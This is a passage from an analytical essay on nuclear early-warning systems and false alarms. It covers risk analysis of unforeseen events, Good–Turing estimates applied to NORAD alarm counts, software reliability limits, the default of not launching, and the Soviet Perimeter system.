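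The deadline is also partly a government's own choice. Pakistan had less than seven minutes between detecting the missile and the crash, and Christopher Clary, a South Asia specialist quoted by Bloomberg News, thought it might have had only seconds to coordinate a response. Pakistan took much longer to decide what the event had been. The day after the crash, its spokesman said it would "wait for India to respond", according to Dawn (2022), and India's explanation came a day later. Pakistan could wait because only one missile had come. Two days were more than enough for the five hours of judgement that a ten-minute deadline would have ruled out.

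## Estimating how much remains unforeseen

The main reply, that good coverage plus a conservative default is enough, helps only if someone can tell whether the coverage is good, which means estimating how many of the events that will reach the sensors are missing from the scenario library. Some of the missing events are unknown unknowns, hazards that analysts have left out without knowing it. Nobody can count these directly, but analysts can sometimes estimate how often they will occur. Similarly, a birdwatcher who saw three new species this morning can be fairly sure that the wood contains more, though she can't name them.

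### A row for everything else

Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the 1970s. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 listed ways a nuclear power station could fail. Critics answered that they would never trust the result, however careful the work, because no finite list could cover everything that might happen.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, took the objection seriously. They defined a risk analysis as a table that answers three questions in each row: what can happen, how likely it is, and how much damage it would do. If *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability and *x* the damage, the risk is the whole table:

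*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

They disliked the shorthand "probability times consequence" because it treats a rare catastrophe as equal to a frequent nuisance. Analysts still use their definition, as Elisabeth Paté-Cornell does in a recent paper on risk for the Hoover Institution. Each row is a category of events, so "pipe break" includes breaks of every size, just as "the cable fails" includes failures caused by trawlers.

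Kaplan and Garrick replied to the critics that every alternative has the same weakness, since a country that builds no reactors will also meet events that nobody listed. Similarly, a president with no written rules will face unlisted events. But the reply shows only that every option leaves something out, and the omissions may be far more dangerous under one option than under another.

Kaplan and Garrick also proposed adding a single row, *N* + 1, to cover all scenarios not otherwise on the list, which makes the table complete by definition. They admitted that this looks like a trick, but thought it improved the discussion because it replaces the question "What about the things that you have not thought of?" with a request for a probability.

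To find the probability, they used Bayes' theorem, which revises an initial estimate as evidence comes in. Suppose events in the "other" row occur at an unknown yearly rate φ. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is *e*^(−φ*T*), so a high rate becomes less credible the longer none occur.

The result depends heavily on the initial estimate. If an analyst starts with an average estimate of *m* events a year, and the uncertainty follows an exponential distribution, the estimate after *T* years without an event is 1/(1/*m* + *T*). If one analyst starts with one event in 10 years and another with one in 1,000, their estimates after 20 years without an event are one in 30 and one in 1,020. These differ by a factor of 34, down from 100.

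A more serious problem is that the "other" row always has a clean record. Kaplan and Garrick noted that no event in that row has ever occurred at any plant, because analysts would have given it a row of its own. At Thule, the moon, electrical noise and satellites all caused alarms within ten months. If analysts had given each one its own row, then in August 1961 the "other" row would have shown no events in the station's entire history. Because analysts remove every event that occurs from the "other" row, the chance of a clean record is 1 whatever the value of φ, so the clean record gives no evidence about φ.

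The remedy is to freeze the list on a set date and count the kinds of event that occur later and aren't on it. By that count, Thule's builders met at least three unlisted kinds of event in ten months.

The "other" row also needs an entry for damage, but Kaplan and Garrick did not suggest one. In missile warning, an unlisted event might lead to a five-minute conference or start a nuclear war. Any average of the two outcomes depends almost entirely on a guess about the war.

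Regulators still raise the critics' objection. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2017) report that the Finnish nuclear regulator, commenting on a proposed waste repository at Olkiluoto, thought current scenario methods might partly lack "comprehensiveness".

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, accounts for unlisted hazards from the start. It covers accidents in which nothing has broken, such as when a working camera fails to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The moonrise alarm was of this type, since the Thule radar was working as designed. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

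| Area | On the list? | Handled safely? | A parallel in missile warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | A catalogued satellite passes over a radar |
| 2 | Yes | No | Test software runs on the live computer, as NORAD's officials had feared before 1979 |
| 3 | No | No | The moon rises over Thule in October 1960 |
| 4 | No | Yes | A trawler cuts a cable at a station with a working second route |

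Engineers try to move scenarios into area 1. When test drives or simulations reveal an unlisted hazard, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and changing the design or limiting where the vehicle may drive can then make it safe. The standard requires engineers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small, but not to prove that area 3 is empty.

This is a more honest aim than completeness, but it works only if someone can tell how large area 3 is. Area 3 can also grow while engineers are working on it, as it did when satellites began to pass over the warning radars. Engineers can observe only the rate at which unlisted scenarios come to light.

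### Kinds that have occurred once

I. J. Good, a statistician, published a way to use that rate in 1953. He credited it to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes during the war. Let *n* be the number of alarms so far, and *n*₁ the number of kinds of alarm that have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next alarm will be of a new kind is

*n*₁ / *n*

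Suppose a warning centre has logged 400 alarms, and 8 kinds have occurred only once. The chance that the next alarm is of a new kind is about 8/400, or 2 per cent. At 50 alarms a year, the centre should expect about one new kind a year.

If an alarm chosen at random from the 400 had arrived last, it would have been new on arrival only if no other alarm was of the same kind. That is true of 8 of the 400 alarms. The next alarm is in nearly the same position as the last one, so the chance that it will be of a new kind is about 8 in 400, or 2%.

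The algebra gives the same answer. If kind *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the chance that the next alarm is new, after *n* alarms, is the sum over all kinds of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. The average value of *n*₁/*n* is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance of a new kind after *n* − 1 alarms. With 400 alarms, the difference hardly matters. We can calculate *n*₁/*n* without knowing the probabilities or how many kinds there are.

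Unlike the "other" row, this method continues to count a surprise after it has happened. The moonrise would count as a kind that has occurred once until the moon caused a second alarm. If engineers eliminate every cause after its first alarm, as good engineers do, every kind will have occurred exactly once and *n*₁/*n* will be 100 per cent. That estimate is correct, because any further alarm would be new, but it makes a well-maintained system look bad. The number of new kinds per year is a better measure.

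Eight is also a small count. Another 400 alarms from the same source could easily have produced 5 or 11 kinds that occurred only once, which would give estimates of about 1.3 or 2.8 per cent.

Even a precise estimate would provide only part of what is needed for the reply. It would give the chance of a new kind of alarm, in area 3 or area 4, but would not separate alarms the rules would handle badly from those they would happen to handle well. It would also leave out events that cause no alarm.

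### What NORAD's counts can show

The best public data are the counts Marsh obtained from NORAD. The routine meetings include those that officers hold when they reposition a sensor.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
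| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The counts give *n* but not *n*₁, because NORAD did not publish what caused each of the 999 conferences on possible threats. As a rough illustration, if the six alarms that reached a threat assessment conference were each the only one of their kind, and the other 993 all belonged to kinds that had occurred at least twice, then *n*₁/*n* is 6/999, or 0.6 per cent. At the 1983 rate of 255 conferences a year, about three new kinds would appear every two years. The true figure could be much higher, since nobody outside NORAD knows how many of the 993 were also the only one of their kind.

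Hart and Goldwater attribute the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 to a rocket body falling past the Mount Hebo radar, simulated data on NORAD's live computers, a Soviet training launch from the Kuril Islands that generated an unusual threat fan (the area the missile might hit), and a failed computer chip. The Good–Turing estimate for these four alarms depends on how one sorts them into types.

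| How one sorts the four alarms | Kinds that occurred once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| By exact cause | 4 | 100 per cent |
| By source: falling debris, a foreign launch, NORAD's own computers | 2 | 50 per cent |
| By whether the sensors had detected a real object | 0 | 0 per cent |

Four alarms are too few for a useful estimate, and a longer log would still raise the problem of how to sort alarms into kinds. The natural rule is to count two alarms as the same kind if the same check leads to the right verdict for both. Under this rule, the alarms caused by test data in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980 are of the same kind, because staff found both errors by checking the sensors.

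A declassified memorandum at the National Security Archive describes an alarm that tests this rule. During an exercise one 6 March, an operator's error at Buckley, a satellite ground station in Colorado, led staff at a sister station in Australia to set a switch wrongly, and the Australian station sent out test data as real. Someone sorting by cause might file this under "test data" with the alarm of 1979, but for choosing a verdict it was a new kind of alarm. This time the false data came from a sensor station, so a comparison with the sensor's own feed would probably have shown the same false launch. The test team recognised the mistake because they knew about the test.

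The counts also omit false messages that NORAD's computers and communications equipment generated before June 1980, because NORAD kept no record of them. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that such messages might occur two or three times a year. Any estimate that uses the earlier log therefore leaves out alarms with the same kind of source as the chip failure.

### When the source of alarms changes

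The Good–Turing estimate assumes that future alarms will come from the same source as past ones, with the same probabilities for each kind. NORAD's yearly counts of possible threats don't fit this assumption. They rose from 43 to 255, whereas if the threats had arrived at a constant rate, chance would have kept most years within about 25 of the average, 143.

Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive new sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's criteria for calling a conference. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reports that foreign launches routinely led to missile display conferences, so the number depended partly on the Soviet test schedule.

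The fall in threat assessment conferences to zero after 1980 is just as hard to interpret. NORAD had corrected the faults behind the earlier alarms, and checking had improved throughout the system. But Marsh adds that by then, if a sensor site did not confirm a launch, NORAD's commander would probably have stopped to look for a fault, whereas in 1979 he would have gone on to the next conference. Some of the fall may therefore be due to a change in what officers chose to call a conference about.

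New technology is the simplest way for the assumption to fail. Suppose the centre with 400 alarms installs a more sensitive satellite that picks up faint events the old one could not detect. The old log has no record of these events, so the estimate of one new kind a year no longer applies. If the estimate were still correct, four or more new kinds would appear in only about one year in fifty, so a year like that would be strong evidence that the source had changed. But the staff would get this evidence only after the new kinds had appeared.

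An adversary is a worse problem, because an enemy who knows the rules can choose an event to exploit them. The 2 per cent is an average over events that nobody chose. An enemy can make sure the next event is new, or imitate something the staff have learned to dismiss, such as radio noise from the sun. Staff would log a successful imitation as another harmless repeat, which would lower the estimate.

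Hart and Goldwater also worried that, although the controllers had done well at recognising false data in June 1980, they might not have been able to deal with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. The senators meant stray errors, but an enemy might also cause such errors deliberately.

Familiar events can also mislead in combination. Borning retells an episode from 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. In one night, the US military headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. A senior American general reportedly feared that this might trigger NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear attack. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the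 bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

A list of false alarms could have included each of these events without including all four in one night. A library of 40 kinds of event has 780 possible pairs and 91,390 possible sets of four. Nobody could stage them all as tests, and most will never occur. A library can therefore cover single kinds of event well but still cover poorly what an operations centre sees in a crisis, when people are also readier to believe in an attack. As far as Borning could establish in 1987, nobody had ever tested the American and Soviet command systems with both on high alert, when one side's alerts might set off the other's.

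### Sixty-six years without a launch

Since Thule opened in 1960, no country has fired nuclear weapons because of a false warning. (India's missile of 2022 was unarmed, and no warning prompted its launch.) At 95 per cent confidence, this record excludes only rates above about 4.5 per cent a year, though many people find it more reassuring than any of these estimates. If such launches happened at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance of none in 66 years would be *e*^(−66λ), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 0.045.

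That is a weak guarantee, because a yearly rate of 4.5 per cent would make at least one accidental launch in the next fifty years about 90 per cent likely. As a rule of thumb, *T* years without a failure put the yearly rate below about 3/*T*. Showing that the rate is under one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 years without an accidental launch.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a Bayesian estimate for a system when the only evidence about it is that it has run for a time *T* without failing. If one starts with no view about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *T*/(*T* + *t*). On that reasoning, 66 years without an accidental launch give an even chance of another 66, and the chance of an accidental launch in the next year is 1 in 67, or 1.5 per cent.

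Some other evidence about warning systems is encouraging, such as how quickly staff have rejected false alarms. But the 66 years cover very different conditions, including the first radars and the emergence of several new nuclear states. The record may also understate the risk, because if an accidental launch had led to a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to count the years. The "other" row has a similar problem.

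The same calculation applies to aircraft controls, which have stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a typical requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

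Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli analysed an experiment in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed its first few bugs. By extending this trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 corrections. Testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

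Car makers have an easier task than NORAD, because a fleet of cars can cover many miles quickly, while NORAD cannot make unfamiliar events happen sooner. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to cover about 270 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they do better. A thousand cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year could do that in under three years.

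Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives inputs only rarely and testers can run each one in a tenth of a second, they can simulate many years of use in a short test. For a system with one input a day, testing to the aircraft target would take 1.3 years, and for one input a month, 16 days. They think few real-time systems qualify, because systems that receive inputs rarely usually need longer for each one. The program that sorts NORAD's possible threats had fewer than one a day in those seven years, but the calculation doesn't apply to it, because the test inputs must come from the same source as the real ones and simulated alarms come from the scenario library.

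Another way to reach a very low failure rate is to combine parts that are only moderately reliable. Separate teams write several versions of a program, and a vote among the versions decides the output. If the versions fail independently, multiplying their failure rates gives a tiny number. Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot establish independence at the level required, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

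Marsh's estimate of one double false alarm in about 19,000 years depends on the same assumption. By the rule of 3/*T*, confirming the estimate from experience would take about 58,000 years without a double alarm.

Official standards have not resolved the difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but another part of the standard states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

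Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot establish the failure rates that avionics require, and questions whether the software needs to be that reliable. For missile warning, the reliability needed depends on what a wrong verdict leads to. If one new kind of alarm a year leads to a short, unnecessary conference, the rules cover events well enough, since NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983 alone. If the same rules launched missiles, one wrong verdict in a thousand years might be too many, and no one could confirm a rate that low from the log of alarms or any feasible test.

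## The default of not launching

The second half of the main reply is that designers can decide in advance how the system will respond to events missing from the library, even though they cannot say what those events will be. If the rule is to hold fire unless the staff have confirmed an attack, then the moonrise, the failed chip and an event that nobody has yet imagined all end with the missiles still in their silos. Designers then need a good test for an attack, and forces that can safely wait for the result, rather than a description of everything that can resemble an attack.

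### Bombers that turn back

A bomber takes hours to reach its target, so commanders can launch it before they know whether an alarm is real. Under Strategic Air Command's "positive control" procedure, crews who took off on a warning flew to a set point outside enemy territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue.

Under a recall system, bombers would go on to their targets unless someone called them back, so they would carry out the attack if the radio failed. Under positive control, they come home unless they receive an order to go on. If SAC's bombers had taken off during the solar storm of May 1967, SAC might have been unable to call them back, but crews who followed positive control would have turned round without a call. The drawback is that a radio failure in a real war would also send them home.

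Bombers that take off on a warning can be recalled, unlike missiles. Taking off still carries risk, because the other side may see it as preparation for an attack, and in November 1961 a communications failure was enough to send SAC's crews to their aircraft. In a study written before the BMEWS radars were ready, a planning board of the US National Security Council doubted that American doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the evidence of a warning system alone (National Security Archive, 2019). President Reagan's directive on nuclear war planning kept the distinction two decades later. It required the forces to be ready to launch recallable bombers on warning, but it ruled out relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner".

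### Waiting for a second kind of sensor

For a missile, the default has to work before launch, while staff are still deciding what the sensors have detected. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, the US military requires two different sources to confirm an incoming missile before a retaliatory launch. This rule, called dual phenomenology, is meant to keep the default in place until the warning is confirmed.

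Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, calculated how requiring two warning systems to agree would affect false alarms and missed attacks. He imagined three independent systems, each of which gives a warning when it counts 11 apparent launches within five minutes, and does so falsely twice a year. If one system is enough to raise the alarm, there are six false alarms a year. If a second system must agree by the same standard, there is one in about 4,200 years. The chance of missing a real attack rises only slightly. If each system detects 95 per cent of attacks, at least one of the three will detect 99.99 per cent, and at least two will detect 99.3 per cent.

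The result depends heavily on the standard for agreement. If the second system has to count only 8 apparent launches, false alarms come once in 31 years. Waiting for both systems also shortens the warning. If satellites give 20 minutes' warning and radars give 10, a rule that requires both gives 10, and faster satellite detection would not lengthen that.

Some attacks would never produce the second report. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, as Hayes describes it, rates a type of sensor "green" when it covers at least 75 per cent of a defined threat area, so a system rated green may still miss a quarter of that area. Even when a satellite and a radar both report an attack, they confirm only that a missile is coming, not what kind of warhead it carries. Acton's *Is It a Nuke?* examines the danger that a state will mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, or the reverse.

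### Forbidding outcomes instead of listing events

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, wants engineers to apply similar thinking to whole weapon systems, including their people and procedures. Engineers would start from outcomes that must never happen, such as an accidental launch, and constrain every part of the system to prevent them.

*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes a US Navy pilot who followed a test plan by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute a better-placed missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile. No component had failed. A list of events would have prevented this only if someone had thought to include an antenna in the way during a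 test. The constraint "never fire a live missile when the pilot has selected a dummy" covers this case without mentioning antennas.

Leveson's method, called STPA, begins with a diagram of which people and machines control which others. Engineers then list the commands that pass between these people and machines and work out when each one would be dangerous. Designers can complete this list, unlike a list of everything that might appear in the sky, because they wrote the commands.

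In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used the method on its missile interceptors shortly before deployment. Leveson illustrates it with a fictional system. One command, "Fire Enable", lets a launcher accept targets, and the forbidden outcome is a launch when there is no threat. The analysts found several ways for it to happen:

- If operators switched off every rule for dropping old targets, the computer would treat a target as active after the threat had gone. An accidental order to engage would then enable the launcher at once.
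- A command meant for a simulator could reach a live launcher in the short interval before the computer learned that the connection had changed.
- The commands to enable and disable the launcher travelled by different channels, so a delayed "enable" could arrive last and stay in force.

The simulator case closely resembles NORAD's alarm of November 1979. The analysts still had to think of each case, so the method narrows the search for scenarios but doesn't end it. It helps most where a machine can enforce the constraint directly. For example, designers could make every "enable" expire after a few seconds, which would also handle delays from causes nobody had considered. Ladkin thought engineers could prove this sort of safety property. "Never fire when there is no threat" is harder, because it still depends on what the sensors can tell apart.

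Leveson also writes that no false alarm in fifty years led to a loss, "mostly because of the very conservative engineering approach" to these systems. Her best evidence comes from bombs, whose designers relied on simple mechanical devices to prevent accidental detonation. The devices worked in accidents such as those at Thule and at Palomares, in Spain. The evidence from warning systems is more mixed. In 1979 and 1980 the engineering itself caused the alarms, through test data on a live computer and a failed chip, and people ended them by asking the sensor sites. But conservative engineering had kept the sensors' own data separate from the faulty computer, so people could check the alarms against it, and had not connected any alarm to a launcher. Leveson's claim is plausible if she mainly means that alarms were not connected to launchers.

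### How sure a government should be

How strong must the evidence be before a government abandons the default? Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real. Let *F* be the loss from launching in error, including the war that would follow. Let *M* be the extra loss from holding fire when the attack is real. *M* covers the missiles the government could have fired but loses in the attack, and whatever follows from having fewer of them. It excludes damage from the warheads already in flight, which will land either way.

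A launch does harm if there is no attack, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding does extra harm if there is an attack, so its expected loss is *pM*. Launching is the better choice only if

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Only the ratio of *F* to *M* matters, so *F* can be set at 100.

| Extra loss from holding, *M* | Launch only if the probability of attack exceeds |
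|---|---|
| 1 | 99 per cent |
| 10 | 91 per cent |
| 100 | 50 per cent |
| 1,000 | 9 per cent |

*M* is small if the country has survivable forces, meaning weapons that could still retaliate after an enemy strike. The main ones are missiles on submarines at sea, which an enemy cannot easily find. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, asked for nuclear forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flash. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, seems to have thought the same. According to a witness cited by the National Security Archive, he told a general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived.

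If *M* is 1, a government can treat almost any doubt as a reason to wait. If its only weapons are in silos that the enemy can destroy, *M* may be 100 or more, and the same rule would permit a launch even when the evidence suggests that an attack is no more likely than not. The default of not launching therefore depends on the submarines as much as on the rule.

Launch on warning weakens the default of not launching. A government that plans to retaliate with missiles it must fire before they are hit raises its own *M*. The Jamestown Foundation reports that China is developing the ability to launch a counterstrike on early warning. The Foundation expects this to create more opportunities for false signals to cause escalation. Small satellites and machine learning may also reduce survivability by making submarines and mobile launchers easier to track, though similar technology may help hide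 them.

Poor sensors add to the danger when *M* is large. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) reported that Russia had one working early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit and large gaps in its radar cover. Its leaders therefore could not use the system to rule out an attack. Under the default this wouldn't matter, because failing to rule out an attack doesn't confirm one. But a leader who expects to lose his missiles in ten minutes may start to demand proof that there is no attack.

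### The same alarm in two different weeks

The threshold is useful only to someone who can estimate the probability of attack, and sensor data alone is not enough to make that estimate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats sensor signals as imperfect evidence that staff use to revise a belief they already held.

Suppose harmless events cause an unmatched alarm, in which only one kind of sensor reports an attack, twice a year. Turner thought two false warnings a year would be acceptable if they did no more than alert the forces. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that half of all attacks would look unmatched because of gaps in coverage or damage to a sensor. In 1,000 years there would be about 2,000 false unmatched alarms and, on average, half a real one. The probability that a given unmatched alarm is an attack is

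0.5 / (2,000 + 0.5) ≈ 0.025 per cent

Now suppose that the same alarm comes during a crisis, in a week when the chance of attack is 1 per cent. The chance of a real attack that looks unmatched is 0.5 per cent. The chance of a harmless alarm that week is 2/52, or about 3.85 per cent. The probability of an attack is now

0.5 / (3.85 + 0.5) ≈ 11.5 per cent

This is 460 times higher, although the sensor readings are identical in both weeks. The difference comes entirely from what people believe about the enemy's intentions, which satellites don't measure.

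If *M* is 1,000, the threshold is 9 per cent, so the government should hold in the ordinary week and launch in the crisis. Its decision would depend on whether the chance of war that week was 1 per cent or half that, and nobody can estimate it so precisely. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* makes the general point that a test of this kind requires a probability of war to start from. But if *M* is 1, the government should hold in both weeks. Even a leader who was certain that an attack would come that week should put the chance that an unmatched alarm was the attack at about 93 per cent, below the 99 per cent threshold. A government with survivable forces therefore doesn't need to estimate the chance of war, at least when its sensors disagree.

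The same calculation applies to alarms in which two kinds of sensor agree. The table uses Turner's two rates of false agreement to give a sense of scale, and assumes that the other half of attacks would produce this kind of alarm.

| Alarm | How often a false one comes | Probability of attack in an ordinary year | Probability in the crisis week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of sensor | Twice a year | 0.025 per cent | 11.5 per cent |
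| Two agree, loose standard | Once in 31 years | 1.5 per cent | 89 per cent |
| Two agree, strict standard | Once in 4,200 years | 68 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

With a threshold of 99 per cent, only a strict match during a crisis justifies a launch. At any other time, a government with survivable forces should wait even when its satellites and radars agree. The yearly chance of attack used here, 1 in 1,000, is invented, but under the looser standard a confirmed alarm would reach 99 per cent only if more than six attacks were expected each year.

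### An attack that looks like a false alarm

An enemy who knew that unconfirmed alarms never led to a launch could try to keep a real attack unconfirmed. In Turner's model, a warning requires eleven launches within five minutes, so ten missiles would never trigger one, and a larger salvo could also avoid triggering one if the enemy spread it out enough. Better sensors can make this worse, because engineers who trusted them to detect almost every missile might raise the threshold to 19 to reduce false alarms, and then 18 missiles could go without a warning. An enemy could also jam one kind of sensor so that the other kind's reports could not be confirmed, or generate false alarms until the staff stopped believing them.

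The reply is that holding fire delays retaliation but does not cancel it. A nuclear explosion is itself evidence of an attack, and STRATCOM's instruction covers the satellites that detect such explosions. It requires the staff to assess every explosion, whatever they had decided about the missiles. An enemy whose attack gets past the default gains only what *M* measures, which is little if the submarines are at sea. Turner adds that deliberate interference is itself a sign that something is coming, though the storm of 1967 showed that the sun can cause interference that looks the same.

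This reply is weakest when a small attack targets the people who give the launch orders. Ten missiles could not destroy a submarine fleet, but they might kill a president and cut off communication with the fleet. Survivable weapons keep *M* low only if someone can still order their use.

### Faults that reach every sensor

In a study from the 1970s that the National Security Archive has published, analysts at the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas called the chance of two different warning systems giving matching false alarms at the same time "infinitesimal". Like Marsh's estimate, this depends on the systems being independent. Turner's figures for a single system show how much independence matters. About 20 false detections an hour produce two false warnings a year if they arrive one at a time. If the same number arrive in pairs, because one natural event registers on two detectors and the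 computer counts it twice, they produce 149 a year, and if they arrive in threes, more than 1,000.

NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show that faults can also arise in the computers that every sensor report passes through. The staff could correct those errors because they could reach the sensors by another route. The two kinds of sensor therefore need separate paths all the way to the people who compare their reports, because a fault in a shared computer can undo the benefit of having sensors that rely on different physics.

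Premise 1 applies to shared faults too, since no designer can be sure of having found them all. But a shared fault is a reason not to fire on confirmed warning, and gives no reason to fire on unconfirmed warning. If a false match occurs once in 31 years instead of once in 4,200, the crisis-week figure in the table falls from 99.9 to 89 per cent, and a government with survivable forces should then wait. Waiting for explosions on the ground avoids the problem altogether, because the evidence no longer comes only from instruments watching the sky.

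### Whether deterrence needs a prompt launch

Supporters of launch on warning argue that the default invites attack, because an enemy who believes that American missiles will stay in their silos may hope to destroy them there. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defence secretary, wrote in 1970 that being able to launch on unambiguous warning would make such an attack "relatively risky and unattractive". In office he supported a plan for launching under attack, which entered the American war plans in October 1979. Other officials wanted only to keep the Soviet Union unsure what the United States would do.

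*Launch Under Attack*, in War on the Rocks, replies that the United States would retaliate against a genuine attack with or without the option to launch under attack, so the option makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. This is a good argument about the decision to retaliate, but it leaves open how much damage the retaliation would do, which an enemy might also care about.

The option may also fail when it is most needed. A 1981 Pentagon report found that it was unlikely to work, either in a surprise attack or with American forces already on high alert. In the high-alert case, the first strikes on the command system would come 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile left the water, and no combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, make a decision and send the order in that time. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that a president could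 decide within minutes, but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

Brown's argument remains serious because the threshold formula takes the chance of attack as given, while deterrence is meant to change it. Suppose a policy of prompt launch halved the yearly chance of attack, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It would prevent an average of one attack every 2,000 years. If the president fired on every confirmed alarm, and false ones came once in 4,200 years, the policy would cause about half as many wars as it prevented. If false ones came once in 31 years, it would cause about 65 times as many. The case for prompt launch therefore depends on how much it deters the enemy and how often shared faults occur, and nobody has measured either. The evidence on shared faults is less reassuring than the evidence on deterrence, and submarines already provide much of the deterrence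 without that risk.

### When no leader answers

The Soviet Union wrote a rule for the case in which an attack had killed or cut off the people who could order retaliation. Its system, Perimeter, is better known as Dead Hand. The most detailed public account is Nicholas Thompson's article in Wired, which IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* summarises. Thompson relied on an interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces.

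In that account, Perimeter stayed off until a senior official switched it on during a crisis. If its instruments then indicated nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, it checked whether the lines to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and no further sign of attack came for a while, it shut down, on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders. If the lines were dead, it passed the authority to launch to a small crew in a protected bunker. If the crew chose to launch, special rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

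No government has published the design, so even the best evidence is testimony.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union built a system to transmit launch orders after a nuclear strike | Named former officers agree |
| It began operating in 1985 | Yarynich's interview |
| It still works, and engineers have improved it | General Viktor Yesin, in an interview that the blog Russian Defense Policy reports |
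| A crew makes the final decision | Yarynich's account |
| A machine watches day and night and can launch by itself | Rumour, which Yarynich's account contradicts |

Perimeter reverses the default of not launching, because silence from the leaders moves the system towards a launch. But this rule applies only after several other conditions hold, the first being that a person has switched the system on, so a broken cable would have no effect in peacetime. During a crisis, a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure could produce the same signal as a successful attack on Moscow. The crew would then have to judge what had happened from inside a bunker, unable to contact anyone who knew more.

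Perimeter's builders may nevertheless have intended it to make war less likely. According to Thompson's article, excerpted in Warfare Sims' *Perimeter, again*, both Yarynich and another insider, Zheleznyakov, said that the aim was to keep Soviet leaders from launching too early. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies loses less by waiting. If Perimeter lowered *M* from 100 to 1, his threshold for launching should rise from 50 to 99 per cent certainty. The secrecy around the system fits this explanation, since Soviet leaders would have known about it, but it could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it. However, both men had reason to describe their work in a good light.

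Yesin's interview also suggests that Perimeter could not have lowered *M* that far on its own. He said that by the time Perimeter operated, Russia could launch only the missiles that survived the first strike. A leader who expected few to survive would still have had a reason to fire early.

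## Default rules for alerts, lost signals and unrecognised events

Holding fire is a cautious default for a country with survivable forces. The cautious default is less clear for the steps before a launch, such as sending bomber crews to their aircraft. A commander who does nothing may lose the bombers in a real attack, but alerting them may frighten the other side into an alert of its own. Strategic Air Command (SAC) faced this choice in November 1961, when it lost contact with the missile-warning radars and NORAD at the same time.

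### Four minutes in Omaha

The Pentagon kept the incident secret for about four months. Fryklund (1962), in *4-Minute Nightmare*, then told the story in the Washington Star.

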